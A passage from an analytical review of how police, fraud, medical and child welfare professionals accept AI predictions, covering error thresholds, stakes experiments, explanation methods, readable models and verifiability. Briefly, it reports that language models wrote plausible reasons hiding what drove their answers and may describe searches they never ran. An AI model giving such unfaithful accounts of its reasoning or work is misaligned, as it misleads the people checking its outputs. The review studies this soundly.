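Some people who work with the police draw a similar distinction without using the formula. *MULTI-CASE* (Fischer, Metz and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that combines text, audio, images and video from an investigation and maps the connections between people, places and events. The researchers showed it to eleven experts in a single three-hour session. After an hour's presentation, the experts took turns using it for five to twenty minutes each while the others watched and commented.

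For tasks such as searching, filtering and linking, experts wanted fewer false negatives from tools that a person steers and fewer false positives from automated systems. This surprised Fischer and colleagues, but it follows from setting the threshold for acting by the costs of error. When an analyst checks each result, a false positive wastes a few minutes of her time, while a miss might lose the case. A retired police commander said that for an analyst "false positives are less of an issue as they can be manually verified". When nobody checks, a false positive can lead directly to harm to an innocent person, so the threshold should be much higher.

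The evidence for this preference is thin. Fischer and colleagues attribute it to three of the eleven participants: the retired commander, a serving federal investigator and an ethics adviser. Most of the others were researchers or worked for a security company. The participants also heard each other's answers, so the three opinions may not be independent.

The ethics adviser pointed out that, for an innocent person, a false positive is worse than a false negative. An analyst may think of a false positive as a few minutes of lost time, but to check it she may have to read a stranger's messages. If the harm to that stranger counts too, the bar for even a preliminary look should be higher, particularly for intrusive material. A criminologist in the group considered images more sensitive than voice recordings, and voice recordings more sensitive than text.

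The complaint about false positives in Nowack and colleagues' interviews suggests that experts will also accept only so many false alarms to avoid misses. Checking one false alarm takes little time, but checking a thousand leaves an investigator no time for anything else.

Fischer and colleagues also found that experts were reluctant to accept fully automated decisions without a rigorous chain of evidence. This requirement is separate from the threshold, because even if a calibrated score of 0.95 were high enough to justify an arrest, it would give a prosecutor nothing to show a court and a suspect nothing to rebut. A chain of evidence also lets someone find the step that went wrong, such as a misheard name in a transcript. The commander expected a person to verify everything before any prosecution.

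The experts may not treat evidence the way they said they would. Fischer and colleagues observed that the experts tended to believe the prototype's results to some degree when they seemed plausible, much as they would believe a colleague, but were much less forgiving of unexpected or contradictory results. An expert who checks only surprising results will miss mistakes that look plausible.

### Higher stakes in experiments

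The bar for acting should move only if one kind of error becomes worse relative to the other. If both kinds become ten times as harmful, the bar stays the same, because 10 / (10 + 200) equals 1 / (1 + 20). Higher stakes alone are therefore no reason to accept more predictions or fewer, though they do justify more effort to check whether a prediction is right.

In experiments, however, higher stakes do affect acceptance, though not always in the same direction. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 German students to choose between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and human experts who succeeded 60% of the time. Each student saw one of six scenarios. A draw from a pack of cards determined whether the chosen option succeeded, and the student earned €4 if it did. In the high-stakes scenarios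 (driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files), 49.3% chose the humans, compared with 29.2% in the low-stakes ones (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather).

On the terms of the experiment, the students were wrong to choose the humans. The algorithm failed in 30% of cases and the humans in 40%, so choosing the humans does more harm as failures become more serious. Outside the laboratory, the students' choice could be easier to defend. A success rate doesn't show which errors an adviser makes, and an algorithm with fewer errors could still do more harm if more of them were misses. People may also consider a machine's error worse than the same error by a person. Meyer cites research showing that people tolerate fewer accidents from autonomous vehicles than from human drivers. If a failure by the algorithm seemed more than a third worse than a human failure,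 choosing the humans would minimise the perceived harm. An expert who expects more blame for following a machine might reason the same way.

The six scenarios differ in much more than their stakes, though. The students may have thought computers were better at forecasting the weather than at driving, regardless of the instructions. They also rated the gravity of choosing recipes at 7.87 out of 10, not far below the 8.68 for criminal case files, so it is unclear what the ratings measured.

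A follow-up experiment fixed the first problem by changing only the stakes. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, 2026) told 150 students that a business decision would have either minimal consequences or dramatic ones that could threaten the company's survival. The success rates were again 70% for the algorithm and 60% for the expert. The share choosing the expert rose from 17.3% when the consequences were minimal to 30.7% when they were dramatic, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

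The paper emphasises a stronger result among the 99 business students, whose preference for the expert rose from 11.5% when stakes were low to 36.2% when they were high. Subtracting these students from the totals shows that preference for the expert fell among the others, from 7 out of 23 to 6 out of 28. Those groups are too small to establish a reversal, but they make it hard to claim that high stakes put people in general off algorithms.

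These students chose an adviser before seeing any advice. An investigator usually decides after seeing a particular prediction, and higher stakes may make people in that position defer more. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 online participants diagnosed an invented disease in virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For one group the disease was mild and the bonus small, while for the other the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and participants could lose a larger bonus unless they were more accurate. The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI but were no more accurate, and they accepted its wrong diagnoses more often.

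Johnson concludes that under higher stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The reported odds ratios don't quite support this. In the low-stakes group, taking longer was associated with roughly three times the odds of sticking with a correct first judgement against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the odds barely changed with time, so longer deliberation no longer helped, but it didn't increase deference either. Both groups also gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake.

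Real money had a better effect in a much larger set of experiments. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked a total of 3,132 participants about small visual details in films. The AI's advice was almost always wrong, so accepting less of it was clearly the right response. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for participants without these stakes, and their share of correct answers was 17% instead of 10%.

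Participants still accepted far too much of the AI's advice. Under those payments, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%, yet participants who could consult the AI declined just 2% of the questions. Their average confidence was about 74%, so answering must usually have seemed worthwhile. They may have applied the right threshold to a badly wrong estimate of their chance of being right, in which case higher stakes alone would do little to correct them.

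Evidence from professionals is weaker. Kim and colleagues surveyed 420 American physicians using a story about a patient and a fictional AI tool. Some physicians decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, which the researchers treated as the riskier decision, and others decided whether to refer the patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The type of decision had no significant effect on the two main outcomes, the physicians' confidence and how much they thought the tool improved care. In exploratory analyses, the prescribing group trusted the tool slightly less and said they relied slightly more on their own examination. These differences were at most about a fifth of a point on five-point scales, and the physicians were describing what they would do in an imaginary case.

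The bar may also differ between prescribing and referring. A referral, like a lead, results in further assessment, while a prescription exposes the patient to a drug. A physician could reasonably need more convincing to follow advice to prescribe than advice to refer, but the same reasoning wouldn't make her more sceptical of advice not to prescribe. The tool's advice varied at random between treating and not treating, but the reported analyses don't separate the two, so they can't show whether the physicians' caution was rational in this sense.

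When one error is worse than the other, the direction of the advice should matter a great deal. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) simulates decisions in which missing a disease is three times as bad as a false alarm. Its simulated experts accept advice to change a negative diagnosis to a positive one more readily than the reverse. The paper assumes this behavior rather than observing it in real doctors.

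Physicians deciding whether to order head scans for injured children showed some sign of the same asymmetry. In *Decision effect of a deep-learning model*, the odds that they accepted the AI's recommendation were 2.7 times as high when they had first decided against a scan as when they had decided to order one. The threshold predicts this if missing a brain injury is worse than an unnecessary scan. The physicians also accepted recommendations more often for children at high risk, with an odds ratio of 15, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to more than 470. The recommendations to add a scan may have been more convincing than those to cancel one, in which case the asymmetry could have appeared without the physicians weighing which error was worse.

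## Whether explanations make experts accept predictions

An expert who knows how probable a prediction must be before she acts may still not know whether to believe the model. Developers often try to help by explaining why the model gave its answer. In several experiments, professionals liked these explanations, and some said the explanations made them trust the model more. But there is little evidence that explanations change how often professionals accept predictions or help them accept the correct ones.

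### What each kind of explanation reveals

A readable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as logistic regression, the standard method in crime linkage. Judd and colleagues fitted several models to cases of romance fraud, in which an offender feigns love to get money. The simplest used only the similarity of two cases, on a scale from 0 to 1:

probability of a link = 1 / (1 + exp(2.96 + 0.0833 × similarity))

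The model gives two cases with nothing in common a 4.9% chance of sharing an offender, and two identical cases a 4.6% chance. So it gives almost the same answer for every pair, and the small difference is in the wrong direction, since similar cases should be more likely to share an offender. Anyone could work this out with a calculator before using the model on a case.

When a model is too complicated to follow, a separate program can estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. A common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. The program treats the features as the team, adds them one at a time, and averages how much each one changes the prediction over every possible order.

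Suppose a crime linkage model has two features, the distance between the scenes and the offenders' methods, and gives the average pair of crimes a score of 0.10. For one pair, the distance alone would raise the score to 0.30, the methods alone would raise it to 0.20, and both together raise it to 0.80.

| | Distance adds | Method adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
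| Method first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two values add up to 0.70, which is how far this pair's score is above the average. With dozens of features, there are too many orders to try them all, so programs estimate the averages.

An analyst who saw only these two values would not know how much of the increase comes from the features' combination. On their own, the features raise the score by 0.20 and 0.10, and the other 0.40 comes from having both together. The Shapley method splits that 0.40 equally between them, so a bar chart of the result looks as if each feature had raised the score independently. The values also describe only how the model reached its score. Distance can contribute 0.40 even if it is poor evidence of a link.

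Other programs calculate each feature's contribution differently. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to their scores, while TreeInterpreter follows the case through the branches of a model built from decision trees. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP to explain the same fraud model's scores for the same payments, showing the top six features each time. Across these payments, LIME's explanations included only 34 of the model's 111 features, SHAP's included 89 and TreeInterpreter's included 107. The reasons an analyst sees for a score therefore depend partly on which program her employer chose.

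A tool can also show similar past cases and their outcomes. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed such a display for child welfare screeners, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The display revealed little about how the model reached its score, because the model gave some factors more weight than others, while the program that looked for similar cases weighted them all equally. The program could therefore pick cases that the model would have scored quite differently. The screeners also objected that deciding a case by its resemblance to earlier ones leads to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies, and the researchers left the display out of their formal study.

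Language models can give reasons for their predictions in ordinary prose. These look most like an explanation from a colleague, but the model generates them in the same way as any other text, and they may not match the calculation behind the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even where A was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. An analyst who confirms that the facts in such a reason are true still can't tell whether they affected the prediction.

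Researchers can instead try to look inside the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods for doing this require specialist knowledge and direct access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A police force that pays to use a company's model usually has neither.

### Trust and acceptance

Before they had explanations, the screeners in the *Sibyl* project tended to ignore the model when they disagreed with it. Zytek and colleagues watched 19 social workers and supervisors from a Colorado county review old cases in three teams. Each case had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. One team said they did not understand the score well enough to use it and wished they knew how the model calculated it.

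The researchers then built a tool that explained the model's score in several ways. Thirteen screeners used it on up to seven cases each, with real descriptions of the suspected abuse but artificial data for the model's factors. They found a list of how much each factor contributed to the score helpful in 92% of their case reviews. A page for testing how the score would change if the facts changed was helpful in only 16%, and a ranking of the factors that most influenced the model's scores overall was helpful in none. Screeners have five to ten minutes per case, so they may not have had time for anything that wasn't about the particular child.

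When asked what made them trust the model, the screeners mentioned the list of factors in 21 of 41 answers. But in 13 answers, they said they trusted it because the score or its explanation agreed with what they already thought. Explanations that increase trust by agreeing with screeners won't help much when the screeners are wrong. It is also unclear how much trust the explanations added, because nobody in the formal study used the score without them. The study could not measure whether the screeners made better decisions, because cases with artificial data have no real outcomes.

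At Delft University of Technology, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, included a group without explanations and measured trust and acceptance separately. Their participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online participants with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, a participant read notes about an area, chose a place for police to patrol, saw the AI's choice, and then made a final decision. Depending on the group, the AI's choice came with no explanation, a text explanation, a chart, or both.

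The officers who saw both text and chart rated their trust at an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. The paper calls this difference significant but reports no test of it, and if the officers were split equally, each group had only three. One officer in the group without explanations thought that using AI in predictive policing was "fundamentally wrong", and in groups this small, that officer's rating could account for much of the gap. Among the online participants, explanations made no detectable difference to trust.

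Explanations made no detectable difference to acceptance. Online participants who saw explanations were about as likely as those who didn't to switch to the AI's choice, and about as likely to agree with it in the end. They were also no better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The officers' results showed no major differences between the groups, but there were too few officers to detect anything smaller than a very large effect. Selten and colleagues had also found that explanations did not change what Dutch police officers did.

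The Delft result on correctness is less informative than it looks because of how the researchers chose the right answers. They fixed them in advance, since nobody can know for certain where a patrol would have done the most good. The AI was right in two of the four rounds in which it had good data about the area, and in two of the four in which it had poor data. An explanation of how good the data was therefore couldn't have helped participants tell the AI's right choices from its wrong ones. Always following the AI would have got four rounds right, and always following the notes would have got five. The officers averaged four and the online participants three.

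### Explaining what a search has missed

Explanations worked better in an experiment where they described a tool's limits. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, asked ten British intelligence analysts to work out who owned a mobile phone linked to the sale of an illegal gun, in an exercise based on a real investigation. The analysts used a system called Pan, which turns questions in everyday language into searches of a database of people, phones, vehicles and companies. Its developers designed it after studying how analysts think when they look for information (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations*).

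All ten analysts saw the results as a network diagram, and five could also read what each search was meant to do and where it stopped. One of these five first assumed that if Pan had found no path between two people, no path existed. After reading in the description that the search went no further than three links, the analyst realised the mistake and took the limit into account in later questions. An analyst in the other group misunderstood a similar limit and dismissed a person in the case as a red herring.

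Everyone reached a plausible answer, but the analysts with the descriptions reached it faster. They paused for more than three minutes between questions less often (p = 0.009), made fewer mistaken statements about how Pan worked (p = 0.005), and made more correct ones (p = 0.042). They showed no detectable advantage in understanding the case itself. The researchers tested only for differences in the direction they expected. Testing in both directions would double the p-values, and the increase in correct statements would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The number of correct statements may also exaggerate what these analysts understood, because they could repeat what they had just read about the system.

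Pan retrieved records and didn't score suspects, so the analysts had no prediction to accept or override. The experiment is still useful for designing prediction tools, because the explanation gave analysts information they could act on. An analyst who knows that a search stopped at three links can ask for the fourth. A chart of feature contributions seldom suggests such a definite next step, though it may remind her of evidence she had forgotten.

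### Speed and correctness in fraud review

Two experiments measured whether explanations improved the decisions of professional fraud analysts reviewing real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved payments with a low risk score and declined those with a high one, so the analysts saw only those in between.

Jesus and colleagues had three analysts work first with only the details of each payment, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. The researchers chose the sample so that about half of the payments were fraudulent.

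| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

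Seeing the score alone seems to have made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seems to have restored most of the lost accuracy. But none of the explanations differed significantly from the score alone on accuracy, frauds caught, honest payments declined or speed. The drop in accuracy when the analysts first saw the score was significant only at the 0.10 level (p = 0.08).

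Part of that drop also came from the larger share of fraud in the second stage. The percentages imply that 53% of its payments were fraudulent, compared with 46% in the first. The analysts approved at least three quarters of the payments in each stage, so they were bound to make more mistakes when there was more fraud. If half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have fallen from about 60% to 53%, or 7 points instead of 11.

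The gain in speed is also open to doubt, because all three analysts went through the stages in the same order and may have sped up because they had practised or were tired of the task.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. As in the analysts' normal work, 15% of the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could pass difficult payments to a senior colleague. In the first experiment, half the payments had been fraudulent. Analysts used to a 15% rate would probably approve too many payments in such a sample, which may be why they caught so few frauds.

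The new experiment judged decisions by money. Accuracy treats a wrongly declined sale of $1,000 and an approved fraud of $40 as equally bad. The researchers instead calculated the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose:

revenue lost = (losses from declined honest payments + losses from approved frauds) / revenue if every decision were right

The losses depend on the size of each payment and can go beyond the sale itself. A customer whose payment fails may never come back. When a fraudulent payment is approved, the retailer loses the goods, pays a bank charge and may attract more fraud.

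The researchers gave analysts random or irrelevant explanations in some cases, to test whether any benefit came from what an explanation said or just from having something to read. With 500 payments in each condition, they found no evidence that any of the three kinds of explanation added to the value of the score. They say this conclusion differs drastically from that of the first study, which they describe as finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But the first study reports no such improvement over the score alone, so the two studies agree more than the second paper suggests.

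Both experiments used the same few analysts, and another team might use explanations better. Both also tested explanations on payments that were hard for the model to classify, where explanations had the least chance of helping. A list of reasons for an uncertain score can't supply the evidence that the model lacked. But retailers need help with these payments, because the model classifies the easy ones automatically.

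Studies can make explanations look more useful than they are if they have no comparison group that sees only the model's predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low oxygen levels in patients when they had a model's predictions with explanations. The anaesthetists might have improved just as much with the predictions alone.

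### Whether the findings apply to language models

The professionals in these experiments saw charts, lists of factors, descriptions of searches or, in the Delft study, sentences built from a template. A language model can write about the particular case and answer follow-up questions, so these results may not fully apply to its explanations.

Trust could well rise without decisions improving, as may have happened among the retired officers. One of them, who saw only text, wrote that the use of everyday language instead of jargon had "helped decide to go with the AI assistant". Clear language is not evidence that the AI has picked the right place, because language models write clearly whether they are right or wrong. Twelve of the online participants said they followed the AI when its explanation was hard to understand, because working out whether it was right took too much effort. Clearer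 writing would remove that reason for following the AI, but it might also leave readers with less reason to doubt the answer.

Hepenstal's analysts benefited from knowing a tool's limits, but that benefit may be harder to reproduce with a language model. Pan's descriptions were accurate because its developers knew what each search did. A language model that describes its own search without a record of it may list places it did not search. Developers could avoid this by having the software record each search and show the record to the analyst.

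Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible. This is a sensible test for written reasons too. To apply it, researchers would give professionals the same predictions with and without the language model's reasons, on cases with known answers. They would include enough wrong predictions to see whether the reasons help people catch them.

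### Whether a high-stakes model must be readable

If explanations added afterwards do so little, one alternative is to use only models that people can read, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about it. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, it misleads the user in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consists of meaningful features, such as age and number of previous offences. Her examples include a model with a few short rules that predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret.

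In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing of a model's accuracy can justify its use even if nobody can explain its predictions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Medicine has also used treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that demanding an explanation could harm patients if it means using a less accurate model.

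They disagree partly about how much accuracy people give up by choosing a readable model. The romance fraud data offers a test of this. Judd and colleagues had 61 solved cases, which form 1,830 pairs, and tested each model on 366 of those pairs, 18 of which were linked. The elastic net in the table is a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights of less useful features, so a person can still read it. A support vector machine, which separates linked from unlinked pairs with a boundary in a space with many dimensions, is much harder to follow. XGBoost combines many decision trees. "Rebalanced" means that the researchers added artificial linked pairs to the training data because real ones were rare, and "filtered" means that they relabelled linked pairs that looked out of place.

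| Model | Links found (of 18) | False alarms (of 348) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one feature | 5 | 43 | 54% |
| Elastic net | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Elastic net, rebalanced | 13 | 201 | 42% |
| Elastic net, rebalanced and filtered | 14 | 254 | 41% |
| Support vector machine | 4 | 28 | 45% |
| Support vector machine, rebalanced | 14 | 181 | 57% |
| Support vector machine, rebalanced and filtered | 15 | 190 | 50% |
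| XGBoost | 13 | 156 | 59% |

The researchers compare the support vector machine they recommend, which found 15 links, with the logistic regression that found five. Most of this threefold difference came from rebalancing, which helped both kinds of model. With the same rebalancing, the support vector machine found only one more link than the more readable elastic net, and raised 20 or 64 fewer false alarms. On these figures, the readable model would perform worse, but by much less than the researchers' comparison suggests.

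But this test can't show whether readable models lose accuracy, because every model performed close to guessing. Ranking the pairs at random would give an AUC of about 50%, and the recommended model scored 49.55%. It flagged 205 of the 366 pairs, and an analyst who picked 205 pairs at random could expect to find about ten of the 18 links. The models would probably do worse on new cases, because the researchers chose each model's settings by how well they worked on the test pairs, and the same victims appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

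Judd and colleagues cite a better test by Tonkin and colleagues (2017), who compared methods on sexual assaults from five countries. One Bayesian method reached an AUC of 91%, and logistic regression reached 87%. That four-point difference could matter to a unit that searches thousands of offences, but it is little reason to dismiss readable models.

The romance fraud study also supports Rudin's doubts about explanations added afterwards. The researchers raised their rating of the support vector machine's explainability from limited to moderate, the same as the elastic net's, after calculating Shapley values for it. Those values rank all 51 features by importance, with the amount of money stolen and whether the suspect was male at the top. The ranking looks like a reasonable account of how the model links cases, but an analyst couldn't tell from it that the model orders pairs no better than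 chance, whereas the weakness of the one-feature logistic regression is obvious from its formula.

However, a model that is readable in principle can still confuse the people who use it. The child welfare model was a LASSO, a regression that sets many weights to zero and that researchers usually consider readable, but it had 461 features and confused the screeners. It used a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, so an age group could seem to matter greatly while the age itself did not. One screener was puzzled that two missing dates of birth for parents appeared to lower the risk. Zytek and colleagues conclude that understandable features may matter more than a simple model for people in this position. Rudin could reply that she does not mean models with hundreds of overlapping features, and the researchers did make the tool clearer by merging related features and showing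 only ten at a time.

London's argument depends on evidence that the model is accurate at the task it will be used for. A retailer can get this evidence for the payments it approves, because cardholders dispute the fraudulent ones. Crime analysts can test a model only on solved cases, which may differ from the unsolved ones they want help with. London's argument therefore gives much weaker support to using an unreadable model for crime linkage, and a readable model at least lets analysts look for obvious mistakes. But if analysts had good evidence that a less readable model found many more real links, rejecting it would be hard to justify.

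## Whether the expert can check the prediction and the model's record

An expert who learns little from an explanation may still be able to check whether the prediction is right. If a search tool reports that the same phone number appears in two case files, an investigator can open both files to check, so the tool's past error rate hardly matters. But a screener who sees a high risk score for a child can't check today whether that child will come to harm next year. She needs to know how often such scores have been right, and she may have no way of finding out.

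### Answers that a person can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person check whether the answer is correct, which is different from understanding how the model reached it. In their main example, a model predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person given only this answer must either solve the maze herself or trust the model. If the model also draws the path, she can follow the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall.

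A model whose answers are easy to check can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and a model that classifies only 10% correctly. If she can always tell when the model is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the rest herself, so she gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right. An analyst can benefit in the same way from a ranked list of mostly unlinked offences, if reading a file settles whether an offence is linked and doesn't take too long.

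A list of the features behind a prediction rarely shows an expert whether the prediction is correct. Suppose a model predicts that a man will be arrested again, mainly because he is 19 and has four convictions. An officer can confirm both facts and still not know whether the prediction is true, because many young men with four convictions are not arrested again. She might also reject a correct prediction because the model relied on a feature that is a bad reason for it. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to work out the case from the beginning. Feature lists are more useful when they expose an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer model that bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung.

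Highlighting the text behind a prediction can be enough for the reader to verify some predictions but not others. If a model outputs that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise, the reader can't be sure, because the rest of the review may be damning. In an investigation, a highlighted line in a bank statement can show that a payment took place, but highlighted threats in a suspect's messages can't show that he means to carry them out.

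Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation describes how the model actually reached its answer. If a language model's answer includes the claim that a witness admitted being at the scene, with a citation to page 40 of her statement, the investigator can read page 40. The citation is useful if the admission is there, even if the model didn't use that page to produce its answer. Explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer are a much bigger problem when the reader has nothing to look up.

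Their evidence is a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that explanations let people verify the model's answers in five of these tasks, which involved mazes, trivia and other factual or multiple-choice questions. In all five, people and models together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, including the fraud review by Jesus and colleagues, people and models together did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the model's answers and confidence scores.

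The pattern is striking, but it depends on someone judging whether each explanation "enables verification", and people who already know that an experiment succeeded may be more inclined to say it does. The theory would be more convincing if researchers classified the explanations before running the experiments. Also, none of the five successful experiments involved a professional deciding a real case.

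Even in a maze, a drawn path that crosses a wall proves only that this path is wrong, and another path may exist. Similarly, checking what a model flags reduces false positives but does almost nothing about false negatives. In crime linkage, an analyst can open the files of the 20 offences on her list and reject the bad matches, but if the model has ranked a real link 500th, she has no reason to open that file.

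Few investigative predictions are as easy to check as a path drawn through a maze. The cross-checking that Woodhams and colleagues observed, for example, gave analysts only partial evidence of a link. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, and suggest that drawing 90% of the path would probably still help.

### Evidence for and against

Tim Miller has proposed decision tools that present evidence for and against several possibilities and leave the person to choose, an approach he calls evaluative AI. Most tools instead recommend an answer and give reasons for it. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin conditions. It rules out unlikely conditions, lists those that remain, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and shows the evidence for and against each. The clinician decides which to examine first. An evaluative linkage tool might show an analyst the unusual behaviours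 that two offences share and the details that don't fit, instead of a score of 0.8. Weighing this evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, so Miller suggests the approach for important decisions that people have time to think about.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) uses Miller's idea to interpret an 18-month case study at a Norwegian hospital. The hospital screens infants for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that specialists can usually diagnose with confidence only between ages one and two. Researchers had trained a model to estimate the risk from a three-minute video of an infant moving. They first tried the standard explanation methods, but these did not satisfy the clinicians. They then built an application around the model. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants and met the developers after each one to discuss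 changes.

The clinicians trusted the predictions once they could examine them and compare them with their own assessments. A simple graph of the prediction was enough, and they did not need to know how the model worked. Sporsem and colleagues propose that developers look for such "evaluative requirements" by watching experts use prototypes.

This is good evidence about what these clinicians wanted, but clinicians who compare a prediction with their own assessment learn only whether the two agree. They also probably couldn't learn much about the model's accuracy from nine infants. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme don't have cerebral palsy. If these nine were typical, there was a 39% chance that none of them had it, and a tool that reported a low risk for every infant would have had roughly a three in four chance of being wrong about at most one. The model also gave only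 a single risk estimate, so the study supports letting experts compare and scrutinise predictions more than it supports Miller's proposal to replace recommendations with evidence for and against.

### How an expert learns whether a model is better

When an expert can't verify a prediction, she can still rely on it sensibly if she knows the model's record. Under what Fok and Weld call strategy-graded reliance, she should accept the prediction if she can expect the model to do better than she would, even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Her strategy can depend on what the model predicts. For example, if she knows that it almost never raises a false alarm, she can accept its alerts and spend her time on the cases it doesn't flag.

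The expert has to learn the model's record, but she may be unable to see it because of her own decisions. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their expert decides a long series of cases, such as whether to order biopsies. In each case, she forms her own yes-or-no judgement and sees the model's. When they disagree, she should follow whichever of them is better, but she doesn't know whether that is her or the model. She therefore combines the two judgements, giving the model's more weight the more she trusts it, and acts if the probability that the patient has the disease reaches her threshold.

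The expert finds out whether the model was right only if she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. Otherwise, her belief about the model stays the same. If the model recommends a biopsy and she overrules it, she never learns whether the recommendation was right, so it can't count for or against the model. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

When she does learn the truth, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. If b is her probability that the model is the better type, her odds are b / (1 − b), and

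new odds = old odds × (chance that the better type gives this answer / chance that the worse type does)

Both probabilities are for cases with the same true answer, so a correct yes counts in the model's favour and a false alarm counts against it.

Suppose an analyst is deciding which fraud leads to pursue. One lead in ten is real, and pursuing a lead always reveals whether it is. The accuracy rates below are invented.

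| | Real leads identified | False leads dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 70% | 80% |
| Better model | 90% | 90% |
| Worse model | 60% | 70% |

If the model flags a real lead, her odds that it is the better model rise by a factor of 1.5, because the better model flags 90% of real leads and the worse one 60%. If it flags a false lead, the odds fall by a factor of three, because the better model flags 10% of false leads and the worse one 30%. If she pursues a lead that the model dismissed and finds nothing, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.3, because the better model dismisses 90% of false leads and the worse one 70%.

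Missing a fraud is seven times as bad as a false alarm, so the expert's threshold for pursuing a lead is a one-in-eight chance of fraud. She follows the model when she thinks the probability that it is better is at least 43%, and follows her own judgement when she thinks it is below 38%. Between those two values, she pursues a lead only if her judgement and the model's prediction both favour it. In this run, the model is the better one.

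| Lead | Analyst | Model | Does she pursue it? | What she finds | Belief that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 50% |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing | 25% |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Never known | 25% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fraud | 33% |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing | 39% |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Never known | 39% |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fraud | 49% |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing | 24% |

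After seven leads, she trusts the better model less than she did at the start. She ignored lead 2 because of the false alarm before it, but it may have been a fraud that only the model detected, which would have been strong evidence in the model's favour.

More cases won't solve the problem. If she followed the better model through 1,000 leads, she would pursue the 180 it flagged and find 90 frauds and 90 false alarms. Each fraud raises her odds by half and each false alarm cuts them to a third, so one of each halves them. She would lose confidence in the model long before the 180th lead. The best evidence for the model is the 810 false leads it correctly dismissed, but she never learns that they were false because she doesn't pursue them.

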